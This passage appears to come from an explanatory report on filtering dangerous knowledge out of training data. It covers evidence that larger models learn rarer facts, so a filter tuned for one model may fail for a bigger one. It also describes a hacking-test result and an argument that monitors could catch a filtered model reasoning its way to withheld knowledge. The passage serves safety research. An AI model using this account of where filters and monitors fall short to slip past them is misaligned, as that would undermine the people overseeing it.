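The results of Gu and colleagues suggest that a filter that works for one model could fail for a larger one. If the frequency at which a model can learn a fact falls with model size as they measured, a model with ten times the parameters can learn facts that are 14 times rarer. Suppose a filter leaves a fact at a tenth of the frequency the smaller model needs. The smaller model would not learn it, but the larger one could learn it from the same corpus. In three families of published models, the researchers also found that larger models generally knew facts that were less popular than those smaller models knew, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each fact appears online.

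Evidence from much larger models is scarce. After Moonshot's measures, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about nine tenths of its score on the company's hacking test. That is a much weaker effect than in the medical experiments, but the measures went beyond filtering the corpus. Finding software flaws also relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which no one wanted to remove.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even if large models could infer the knowledge that was filtered out. A model without that knowledge would have to work out the answer step by step, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to detect the attempt. They call for experiments on models with more than seven billion parameters. Until such results exist, a developer cannot assume that a joint miss rate low enough for one model will be low enough for a larger one.
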